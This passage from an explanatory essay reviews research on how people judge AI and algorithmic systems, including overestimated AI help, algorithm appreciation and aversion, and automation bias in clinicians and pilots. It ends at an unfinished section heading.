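The last score comes from 3,543 other people who had taken the same test without help, so that comparison is rough. Still, all three estimates were too high. These participants overrated the machine, which fits the claim, but they also seem to have overrated themselves.

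Moore and Healy's model can't fully explain the first row. Before they started, participants expected to get 16.0 right with ChatGPT's help. If the work had given them a rough but fair impression of how they were doing, their estimates should have fallen towards 13. Instead they rose to 16.5, so the impression must have been misleading. This may be because quick, fluent answers from AI remove the feeling of difficulty that usually prompts people to check their work, as *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question, and many pasted the question in and accepted the answer.

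A second experiment with 452 people added a group who worked without AI and a bonus for correctly estimating one's own score. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the people using AI again scored higher than the others and again overestimated their scores, despite the bonus. In the first experiment, people with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their scores less accurately.

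Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI. That conclusion comes from a statistical model, but in the raw averages, the lowest-scoring group overestimated its score by more (4.5 problems) than the highest-scoring group did (1.7). However, most participants' scores were close together, so luck probably strongly affected who ended up in which group.

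The size of the overestimate depends on the chatbot, and GPT-4o got about a third of these problems wrong. Participants' estimates of what they could do without help hardly changed, from 11.64 before the task to 11.61 after it, so the result isn't evidence that using AI makes people think better of their own minds. *Designing Against Deskilling* also found no reliable difference in how accurately people who had used AI and people who hadn't predicted their final test scores.

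### Which abilities people underrate

People don't generally underrate their own minds. They usually rank themselves too high on common abilities and overestimate their scores on hard tests. They also tend to give their own opinions more weight than other people's advice, which doesn't suggest a general lack of faith in their own minds. But they do underrate themselves in some predictable ways. They rank themselves too low at skills that nearly everyone finds hard, slightly underestimate their scores on easy tasks, and expect too little from further study or another ten minutes of thought.

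If people overlook how much their brains do when they see, move or make an expert decision, they will underestimate what a machine must do to match them. The surgeons' omissions and the history of computer vision suggest that people do overlook it. This kind of underrating matters most for judging machines, but it is also the hardest to measure. A quiz score can't measure it, because someone can know exactly how well they recognise faces and have no idea how much their brain does to recognise one.

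## Do people expect machines to perform better than they do?

How accurately people guess ChatGPT's scores has depended on the questions. In 2023, people predicted its average score on school maths problems almost exactly. In 2024, others estimated that it got about 18 of 20 law-school logic problems right, when it got fewer than 14. On most other tasks researchers have tried, people expected too much, though newer machines have since met some of those expectations.

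### Trivia

In the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, participants who never saw any true scores estimated the AI's score at 3.0 points out of 12 above their own. They also placed other people's scores above their own, but by only 0.8 points, so modesty explains only a small part of the AI gap. This gap was largest when participants thought they had done badly. On those sets of questions, they lowered their estimates for other people but gave the AI about the same score as usual.

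These figures compare one belief with another. The other two-thirds of the 203 participants provide a better test, because the researchers told them their own and their partner's actual scores after each set. The partner was either a person or an older language model, such as UnifiedQA or a version of GPT-3. Strong partners of both kinds got about 78% of the questions right (9.3 out of 12), and weak ones got about 44% (5.3).

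Participants corrected their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end of the sixteen sets, they still rated the strong AI about 0.6 points above equally strong people, and the weak AI about 0.2 points above equally weak people.

Part of what looks like faith in machines was a more general error, which participants made about human partners as well as AI. Participants with weak partners outscored them by about 3 points, yet even at the end they thought that they and their partners were doing about equally well.

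A current model would get nearly all such questions right. The participants with weak partners averaged about 8 out of 12, so a machine with a perfect score would beat them by almost 4 points. Someone who expected a 3.0-point gap today would, if anything, be underrating the AI. The 0.6-point gap is harder to dismiss, because it comes from comparing people's opinions of two equally accurate partners. But the experiment would be difficult to repeat today, since few people could match a current model at trivia.

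Researchers can still find trivia questions that a particular model gets wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used six questions about films, chosen because people find them hard and because the model in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, was likely to make up answers. Almost any expectation of the model's score on such a quiz would be too high.

### Algorithms that assess people

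Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, studied machines that most people never use but that can affect their lives. Interviewers asked a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany to imagine 100 insolvent people and say how many of them the credit agency Schufa would rate as solvent. They also asked about the opposite mistake, and about COMPAS, a program used in the American justice system to predict whether offenders will commit another crime.

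Rebitschek and colleagues combined each person's two guesses into one figure, the average share of each group that the person expects the program to get right. Someone who expects it to misjudge 30 of 100 insolvent people and 10 of 100 solvent people thinks it gets 70% and 90% right, which averages 80%, or 0.80. The researchers compared this figure with the AUC, a standard measure of accuracy. For credit scoring, the AUC is the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repays. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect program 1.

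| | Average estimate | Actual AUC | Respondents who guessed too high | Respondents who guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 0.80 | 0.81 | 45.5% | 33.0% |
| Reoffending | 0.75 | 0.68 | 61.0% | 24.9% |

The last two columns leave out people whose estimates were within about 0.05 of the actual figure. In these results, most people overrated the program that predicts reoffending, but the average estimate for credit scoring was almost right.

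This comparison probably makes the respondents look more accurate than they were. The AUC measures how well a program ranks people, and once someone draws a line between "safe" and "risky", the share the program gets right is usually lower than its AUC. If the risk scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a program with an AUC of 0.81 can get about 73% of each group right, and one with an AUC of 0.68 about 63%. By that standard, respondents overrated credit scoring by about 7 percentage points and the prediction of reoffending by about 12. Schufa also supplied its own accuracy figure, so the true one could be lower.

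But half of the respondents answered some of the questions about human experts instead, and in general they expected experts to make about as many mistakes as algorithms. They thought a job-screening program would overlook about 5 fewer suitable applicants in 100 than a personnel manager would, but that a program judging whether someone lives healthily would make one or two more mistakes per 100 than a human would. They may have expected too much of any attempt to predict behaviour.

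They also did not think the programs were infallible. They thought that about one in four algorithmic decisions was wrong, but would accept an error rate of only 5% to 7%. Someone with these views can overrate an algorithm and still object to its use.

### Time saved on small tasks

People also have expectations about how much a machine will help them. Yu and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,691 American adults in all. In the second, 600 people predicted how much time and mental effort simple tasks would take, such as naming five Olympic medallists or summarising a short article. Another 1,001 people did the tasks, either alone or with a chatbot running GPT-4o.

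| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with the chatbot | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| **Time saved** | **55.7 seconds** | **7.5 seconds** |
| Effort alone (7-point scale) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with the chatbot | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| **Effort saved** | **0.90** | **0.62** |

People predicted how long they would take on their own to within about 5 seconds, a difference small enough to be chance, but they overestimated how much time the chatbot would save, expecting it to halve the time they needed. They also misjudged their own effort, expecting the tasks to be more tiring than they were.

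These results are much better evidence that people overrate their machines than that they underrate their own minds. People expected about seven times the time saving they would have got, but overestimated their own effort by only 0.3 points. They may also expect a task, such as washing the dishes, to be tiring without thinking they are bad at it.

The people making predictions seem to have forgotten how much of the work they would have to do themselves, and did not necessarily overrate what the chatbot knew. People who used the chatbot spent all of their time writing prompts, which took an average of 48.7 seconds, and dealing with the replies, which took 37.6. On the easier tasks, they took 10 seconds longer than people who worked alone.

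Some people in the prediction group estimated how much time they would save with help from another participant, whom the researchers described as highly intelligent. They expected to save only about 11 seconds. Perhaps they allowed for the time it takes to explain a task to a person, but not to a machine.

A cleverer model would not have saved these users much time, because they would still have had to write the prompts and read the answers. This finding may stay true for longer than the one about trivia, at least until people can get help without asking for it. However, the researchers compared one group's average prediction with another group's average time, so the study shows that the average prediction was wrong but not how wrong any one person was.

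### Time saved by programmers

Professionals can make the same mistake about work they know well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

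Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The experiment was small, and the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, but a 20% saving is far outside that range. The programmers had also recorded the time each task took, so their own records contradicted their overall impression.

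People who did not take part were even further off. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other programmers or later models. These projects were large and had strict standards, and the programmers already knew them very well, so AI had less to add. A beginner on an unfamiliar project might have gained a lot from the same tools.

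METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, reported in February that AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025. Its second experiment, which began in August 2025, included 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with a slowdown of up to 9%.

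METR considers these data unreliable, for several reasons:

- More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI.
- Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.
- The pay had dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which may also have affected who joined.
- Some programmers worked on other things while AI agents did a task, so they found it hard to say how long the task had taken.

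The missing programmers and tasks are probably the ones AI helps most, so the real saving is likely larger than the estimates. If so, a programmer who thought AI saved 20% of their time was badly wrong in spring 2025 but may have been right, or even too cautious, a year later.

Estimates have risen too. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median estimate among 349 technical workers was that AI had made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it had increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR could not check these figures against measured results, but it gives some reasons to doubt them. Its own staff, who are likely to know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Of the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, METR could inspect the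 public work of two, and it concluded that both had exaggerated.

### Reputation

Most people hear about an AI system before they use it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's opinions of a system depend more on what they heard or on how it performs. The study gave each of 162 Americans one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. A web page introduced the model. A third of the participants read a true description, a third read that they were getting a better model than they were, and the rest read that they were getting a worse one.

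Before using their model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. Everyone then worked with their model to create an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. Afterwards, the gap between the groups had narrowed but not closed. People with better models produced better work, and the descriptions made no detectable difference to its quality. But the quality of people's work did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. Opinions improved when the model met people's expectations and when people felt more capable of working with it.

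People who had read the flattering description lowered their ratings and people who had read the unflattering one raised theirs, so they seem to have noticed something about the product. Morabito and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that users are "still rating the pitch, not the product". Opinions need not rise when people do good work, because someone who expects GPT-5 to be excellent and then does excellent work with it has no reason to change their mind. The measure of quality was also rough, since GPT-5 graded the work and its grades agreed only modestly with those of human graders, who agreed no better with each other.

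*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people's opinions of an AI depend slightly on its performance. Participants compared the AI with themselves and with the average person. In both comparisons, those who had received judgements from a less accurate AI rated it about 0.3 standard deviations lower than those who had received judgements from a more accurate one rated theirs.

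### Machines that did nothing

People can expect a machine to improve their performance even when it does nothing. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked people to solve word puzzles and led some of them to believe that an AI was adapting the task to help them. There was no AI, and all the puzzles were equally difficult. People who believed in the AI expected to do better, and they still expected this after finishing the puzzles.

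Their expectation may have been partly correct. In a follow-up, *AI enhances our performance* (2023), participants performed better and responded faster with a fake AI, even when the researchers told them it would work badly. As with a placebo, their belief seems to have helped although the AI did nothing. The improvement came from people's own minds, so anyone who credited the AI with it was overrating the machine and underrating themselves, which is close to the claim as a whole.

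In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), Lee, Amores and colleagues gave 238 people made-up predictions about how they would invest in future, supposedly from an AI, astrology and a personality test. People who received favourable predictions rated the validity of the AI's at about 5.1 out of 7, the personality test's about the same, and astrology's 0.66 points lower. People who received unfavourable predictions gave ratings about 1.2 points lower, which puts the AI slightly below the middle of the scale. Participants who believed the fake AI predictions seem to have been swayed at least as much by flattery as by faith in machines.

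Belief in an AI's predictions can also cost people money. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes experiments with 1,305 people based on Newcomb's paradox, in which a player can take a closed box alone or with a guaranteed sum of money. A predictor has put a larger prize in the box only if it foresaw that the player would take the box alone. In the experiments, the predictor was an AI, and participants were not told how reliable it was. Believing that it could predict their behaviour led participants to give up the guaranteed sum. This shows that people will act on a high opinion of an AI without evidence for it. It does not show that the opinion is too high, because that depends on how well the AI predicts.

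### Bias or a reasonable guess?

Someone who knows nothing about a particular machine has to guess how well it performs from what they know about other machines. Calculators are good at arithmetic and search engines are good at finding facts, so it is sensible to expect an unfamiliar AI to be good at both. If people guess this way, they should expect more of machines than of people on some tasks but not others.

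On some tasks, people expect machines to perform better than they do. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, had participants watch a person and a robot decide which of two grainy images contained faint stripes. The two were equally accurate and fast, but participants thought the robot was more confident (54.2 out of 100, versus 45.7 for the person) and more competent. The difference in confidence was smaller when the task was to decide which of two countries had more people (63.2 for an algorithm, 59.1 for a person). There was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

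*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) similarly found that, for one set of questions, people expected emotional support from a human 94% of the time and from an AI 58% of the time. They expected more information from the AI.

Colombatto and Fleming's last experiment suggests that such impressions come from an algorithm's past accuracy. Participants first watched one algorithm get 79% of its answers right and another get 54%. The researchers then made the two equally accurate, but participants still rated the one with the better record as more confident (58.9 compared with 55.1). Colombatto and Fleming describe people's higher ratings for AI as an "illusion of confidence". But participants in this experiment could no longer see which answers were right, so it was sensible to keep relying on each algorithm's record, even though it misled them.

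If people's higher expectations of AI are a reasonable guess, they should shrink with evidence, and in the trivia experiment they mostly did. Without feedback, people rated AI 2.2 points higher than other people (3.0 minus 0.8). By the last set, after feedback on the previous fifteen, the gap was 0.6 points for strong partners. Someone who gave their first opinion as much weight as *n* sets of evidence would keep *n* / (*n* + 15) of the original gap, so a gap of 0.6 means *n* is between 5 and 6. For weak partners, *n* is between 1 and 2. People who learn at this rate are a little slow to change their minds, but that is hardly irrational.

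The experts' forecasts about programmers were also reasonable at the time. Two earlier experiments with simpler programming tasks had found that AI made people 21% and 56% faster, and the experts' forecasts of 38% and 39% fell between those results.

The programmers are harder to excuse, because they had watched themselves work and still barely changed their minds. But each completed only about 15 tasks of very different lengths, and never did the same task both with and without AI, so they could easily have missed a 19% slowdown. They still had no good reason to conclude that AI had made them faster, so they were probably relying on their original expectations.

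Yu and colleagues' third experiment is the best evidence of a bias that experience doesn't correct. People who had to use the chatbot for the first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who had to do the first two alone. They were also less likely to agree that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, although people who chose the chatbot for them took about 7 seconds longer. Unlike the trivia players, they weren't told how they had done. Experience with a machine may correct people's expectations only when they can see the results.

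Experience can also make people expect too little of machines. According to *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), people who see an AI system's weaknesses early tend to underestimate it afterwards.

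## Do people trust machines over their own judgement?

People can ignore a machine's advice even when they expect it to outperform them, and they can follow its advice despite doubting it. Experiments on advice mostly find that people give it too little weight, whether it comes from a machine or another person. Experiments on automation bias find that people make avoidable mistakes by following machines. The same habit can produce both results, even though they seem contradictory.

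### How far people move towards advice

In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then makes a final one. From these three numbers, researchers calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds. Her adviser says 163, and she changes her guess to 149. She has moved 6 of the 20 pounds between her first guess and the adviser's, so the weight of advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if she had ignored the adviser and 1 if she had copied the adviser's guess.

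Her 0.3 is typical. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people usually move 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's estimate. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) called this egocentric discounting. *Receiving other people's advice* reports that people who know more about a subject discount advice more, which is sensible if their own estimates are better.

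For most people it is a mistake, though often a small one. Suppose that the woman and her adviser are equally accurate, that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. If she gives his advice a weight of *w*, her average squared error is multiplied by (1 − *w*)² + *w*². The best weight, 0.5, halves the error, and a weight of 0.3 cuts it by 42%, so she gets most of the benefit even if she takes less advice than she should. But the weight can vary a lot around an average of 0.3. *Seeking advice* notes that people combine the two estimates only some of the time, and when they keep their own, they gain nothing.

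### One number, two labels

Logg and colleagues tested whether people discount a machine's advice more than a person's. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, and gave all of them the same advice, 163 pounds. This was the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound below his actual weight. The researchers described the number in two ways, both true. Some participants read that it was the average guess of people in a past experiment, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from past participants' guesses.

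Participants gave the people's advice an average weight of 0.30 and the algorithm's advice 0.45. Logg and colleagues called this preference algorithm appreciation, and found it again when people forecast the popularity of songs and guessed who would find whom attractive. When researchers in the field were asked to predict the attraction result, they expected the opposite.

Neither group trusted the advice over their own judgement. Even those who believed it came from an algorithm kept more than half of their original guess. The advice was the average of 415 guesses, which is usually far more accurate than one person's guess, so the best weight to put on it was close to 1, and people should have kept almost none of their own guess. Algorithm appreciation made this mistake smaller, so in this experiment it is not evidence that people overrate algorithms.

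Participants' preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another person's. In an earlier working paper, *Theory of Machine*, Logg (2017) linked this to excessive confidence in one's own knowledge. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than the public did and were less accurate as a result.

If an experiment only lets people choose between their own judgement and a machine's, it can't show which of the two they have misjudged. Someone who rejects a good algorithm may be underrating the algorithm or overrating their own judgement.

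### After the machine makes a mistake

The best-known experiments on rejecting algorithms have this problem, though they also partly solve it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to use application data to predict how well business students had done on their course. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results. Some watched a statistical model make the forecasts, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts for ten more students or on the model's.

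The model forecast more accurately than people in all five studies. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they forecast students' success, and about 90% larger when they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 saw the model do better. Yet people who had seen both sets were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen its forecasts.

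Participants in the first study also rated their confidence, from 1 to 5:

| | Confidence in the model | Confidence in their own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen neither perform | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Had seen both perform | 2.63 | 2.66 |

The fall in the first column may have been a fair correction. The model's average error was large, about 23 percentiles, and participants had read that it was a sophisticated model built by thoughtful analysts. The result in the second column is harder to defend, because these participants had seen themselves miss by about 27 percentiles and their opinion of themselves hardly changed.

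However, self-regard can't be the whole explanation, because in one study seeing a model's mistakes put people off it even when the alternative was a stranger. People may forgive machines less. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Madhavan and Wiegmann found that people penalised machine experts more than human ones for the same error rate. But Yaniv and Kleinberger found signs that human advisers, too, lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

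Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, participants who hadn't seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human. Participants lost trust in it only after seeing it perform, so trust came before distrust, as Lovelace described. Researchers nonetheless often cite the experiments as showing that people distrust algorithms in general.

Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, note that participants in the experiments also had to make a single decision to accept or reject the algorithm for the whole task, without learning the outcome. When people can decide repeatedly, case by case, they consider their own confidence, the machine's confidence and its past accuracy. In one set of experiments that Steyvers and Kumar describe, people's strategy was close to the best possible.

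*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found a milder reaction to errors. In the experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They could then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool's success rate had stayed the same, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so people lowered their bids by much less than the errors warranted. Even when it made only one error, they undervalued the tool, or perhaps doubted their own ability to write the prompts, which was part of the task. Mistakes on easy diagrams did not reduce bids detectably more than mistakes on hard ones, contrary to what human projection predicts.

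### What flips the preference

Results point both ways. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated each situation on whether people would see AI as more capable than humans at the task and whether the task seemed to call for treating someone as an individual.

People preferred AI only when it seemed more capable than humans and the task didn't seem personal. They then preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and in all other situations they preferred humans by 0.50. If ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 58% of the time when those conditions held, but only about 36% of the time otherwise. According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales and estimating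 a painting's age.

Most of the results come from situations that favour humans. In the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, an analysis without outliers has 106 results in the group that favours machines and 300 in the other three. Weighting each group by its number of results gives an overall preference for humans of about 0.2. Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), found an average of 0.21 in the same direction across 440 results on consumers. These averages depend heavily on which situations researchers chose to study, because researchers will find more aversion to machines in moral decisions and medical care than in sales forecasts.

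People prefer a machine when they think it is better at the job, as we would expect of sensible people. The coders rated how capable AI seemed, not how accurate it was, so the meta-analysis can't show whether people were right. It does count against the idea that people revere or despise machines regardless of the task. People also showed a weaker preference for AI in what they did than in what they said.

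### Following a machine into a mistake

Participants who get advice about a man's weight receive it slowly, one number at a time, with nothing else to do, whereas pilots and doctors must use machines while they are busy. In Skitka's simulated flights, students often followed an automated aid's bad instructions and missed events that it failed to flag.

The same students had underestimated the aid's accuracy, so a high opinion of it doesn't explain their mistakes, but the way they divided their attention might. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey covering aviation, medicine and the military traced both over-reliance on automation and the failure to check its advice to how people divide their attention. Someone with several jobs to do will look less often at whatever an aid seems to be handling, and can do so without thinking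 the aid especially good.

Doctors follow bad advice too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
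|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. The first column gets less attention, but it shows that the same radiologists who followed wrong suggestions also rejected correct ones about a fifth of the time.

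Newer trials have tested advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

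Doctors with error-free recommendations chose the wrong leading diagnosis in 9.5% of cases, compared with 23.9% for doctors whose recommendations contained errors for three of the six patients. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively. These figures average over all six patients, so if the errors did no harm on the three with sound recommendations, the gaps between the groups must have been about twice as large on the other three. Doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

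The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that these doctors would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it.

People may also follow wrong advice simply because it is advice, whoever gives it. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. If this holds generally, part of what researchers call automation bias would also occur with human advice.

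### When deference pays

In all these experiments, researchers planted mistakes, often many. Following a machine that is usually right can be a good policy, but it fails if a researcher makes the machine wrong half the time. Whether this objection holds depends on how accurate the person and the machine are.

Suppose a doctor is right with probability *h* and a machine with probability *a*, and that their errors are unrelated. When exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is the machine is

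*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

For a doctor who is right 80% of the time:

| Machine's accuracy | Chance that the machine is the one that is right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 83% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 70% | 37% |
| 50% | 20% |

Doctors who have no other clue about who is right do better by deferring to the machine whenever it is more accurate than they are. The machine was right 70% of the time in the last 40 mammograms and 50% of the time in the flawed half of the Pakistani trial. A doctor who had learned to follow a machine that was right 90% of the time would have had a good rule before the experiment, but the machine in the experiment was less accurate.

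Overall accuracy also depends on how many of the suggestions are deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the second part of the experiment, overall accuracy is 62%. If only 5% are wrong and the radiologists behave the same way, it is 77%.

The objection is weaker in the cockpit. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, so they only needed to look at them, not choose between their own judgement and the aid's. Since 6% of the aid's instructions were wrong, checking every one was worthwhile if obeying a bad instruction was more than about 17 times as bad as having to glance at the gauges. The students thought about 18% were wrong, which would lower that threshold to about six times, and shutting down an engine by mistake is surely worse than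 that.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test of doctors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, leaving the machine's mistakes as they were. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 exam questions, saw an AI assistant's answers and sources, and could then change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

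The researchers' figures can be rearranged to show who was right at the start of each of the 736 decisions:

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right at first** | 473 | 48 |
| **Doctor wrong at first** | 171 | 44 |

On these questions, the doctors made more errors by rejecting the assistant's right answers than by accepting its wrong ones. They abandoned a right answer for the assistant's wrong one in 17 of 48 cases (35%), which, on its own, would look like a worrying amount of automation bias. They also failed to accept 61 of the 171 corrections it offered. If they had copied the assistant every time, they would have got 644 answers right (87.5%) instead of 608.

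The doctors' choices varied with whether the assistant's sources seemed to support its answer. They rejected its wrong answers in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support them, but accepted them in 15 of 23 cases when one did. Apparent support was a real clue, because the assistant was right more often when it was present, but the doctors relied on it too much. In 75 cases without apparent support, either the doctor or the assistant was right, but not both. The assistant was right in 50 of these, and the doctors took its answer in only 17 of those 50.

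Copying the assistant would be a worse policy if its mistakes did more harm than the doctors' own, and exam marks can't measure harm. The doctors also couldn't have known in advance that it would beat them.

Deferring to a machine can make people's judgements worse even when researchers haven't planted errors in its advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 assessments in which pathologists judged, with AI support, whether a sample's percentage of tumour cells was above or below 25%. They reversed their first judgement to match the AI 67 times, and 38 of those reversals were from right to wrong. The study reports these 38 of 560 assessments as a bias rate of about 7%. But in most of the assessments the pathologists could not have made this error, because the AI was right or agreed with them, so the share of misleading advice they accepted must be higher.

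### Good advice that people turn down

Several medical trials find that doctors gain little from a machine that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. Those doctors had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The doctors with access may have rejected good answers, or asked questions that didn't produce them. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors using it had no clear advantage over the AI alone.

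Not knowing how good the machine is can't fully explain this. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, asked Londoners whether 160 pairs of photographs each showed one person or two. Participants judged each pair alone and then again with a face recognition system's verdict. They had read that the system was over 99.9% accurate on similar tests, and it got every pair right, but none of the participants did, even with its help.

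A single mistake in 160 would rule out a perfect score, so this result alone doesn't show that people distrusted the system much. But Mueller and colleagues also describe five earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock, in which people knew exactly how accurate the system was and still overturned many of its correct decisions. On average, people using the system did far worse than the system alone.

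Greater caution might not help. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, gave 94 people the verdicts of a face-matching program that was right about 93% of the time, and varied only the accuracy they claimed for it. When participants believed the program was 70% accurate instead of 95%, they caught more of its mistakes but also overruled more of its correct verdicts, and their total scores did not differ reliably.

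### Why people do both

In a hypothetical example, someone disagrees with a machine 100 times. The machine is right in 70 of these cases and the person in the other 30. The person can't tell when the machine is right, so they accept its answer half the time, more or less at random. They therefore accept 15 of its 30 mistakes and reject 35 of its 70 correct answers. A researcher who counts only the accepted mistakes will report automation bias, and one who counts only the rejected correct answers will report algorithm aversion, even though the person had the same moderate trust in the machine throughout.

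This explains how people can appear to trust machines too much and too little at once. It doesn't explain why they lean one way in some settings and the other way elsewhere, for which the design of the task seems to matter more than any general opinion of machines:

- **Who answers first.** In a judge-advisor experiment, people commit themselves before they see the advice, and then have an answer to defend. In a cockpit the aid often speaks up before the pilot has formed a view. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance.
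- **Whether people see the results.** Dietvorst's participants learned the true answer after every practice forecast, so every error by the model was visible. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, and an unnoticed mistake afterwards would have looked like another success.
- **How hard it is to check.** Explanations from an AI reduce over-reliance when they make its answer easy to verify compared with solving the problem alone, *Trusting the Tool* reports, but otherwise can increase it.

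Better clues about the accuracy of individual answers can help where general caution doesn't. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of the recommendation's accuracy, as judged by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

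### When practice stops

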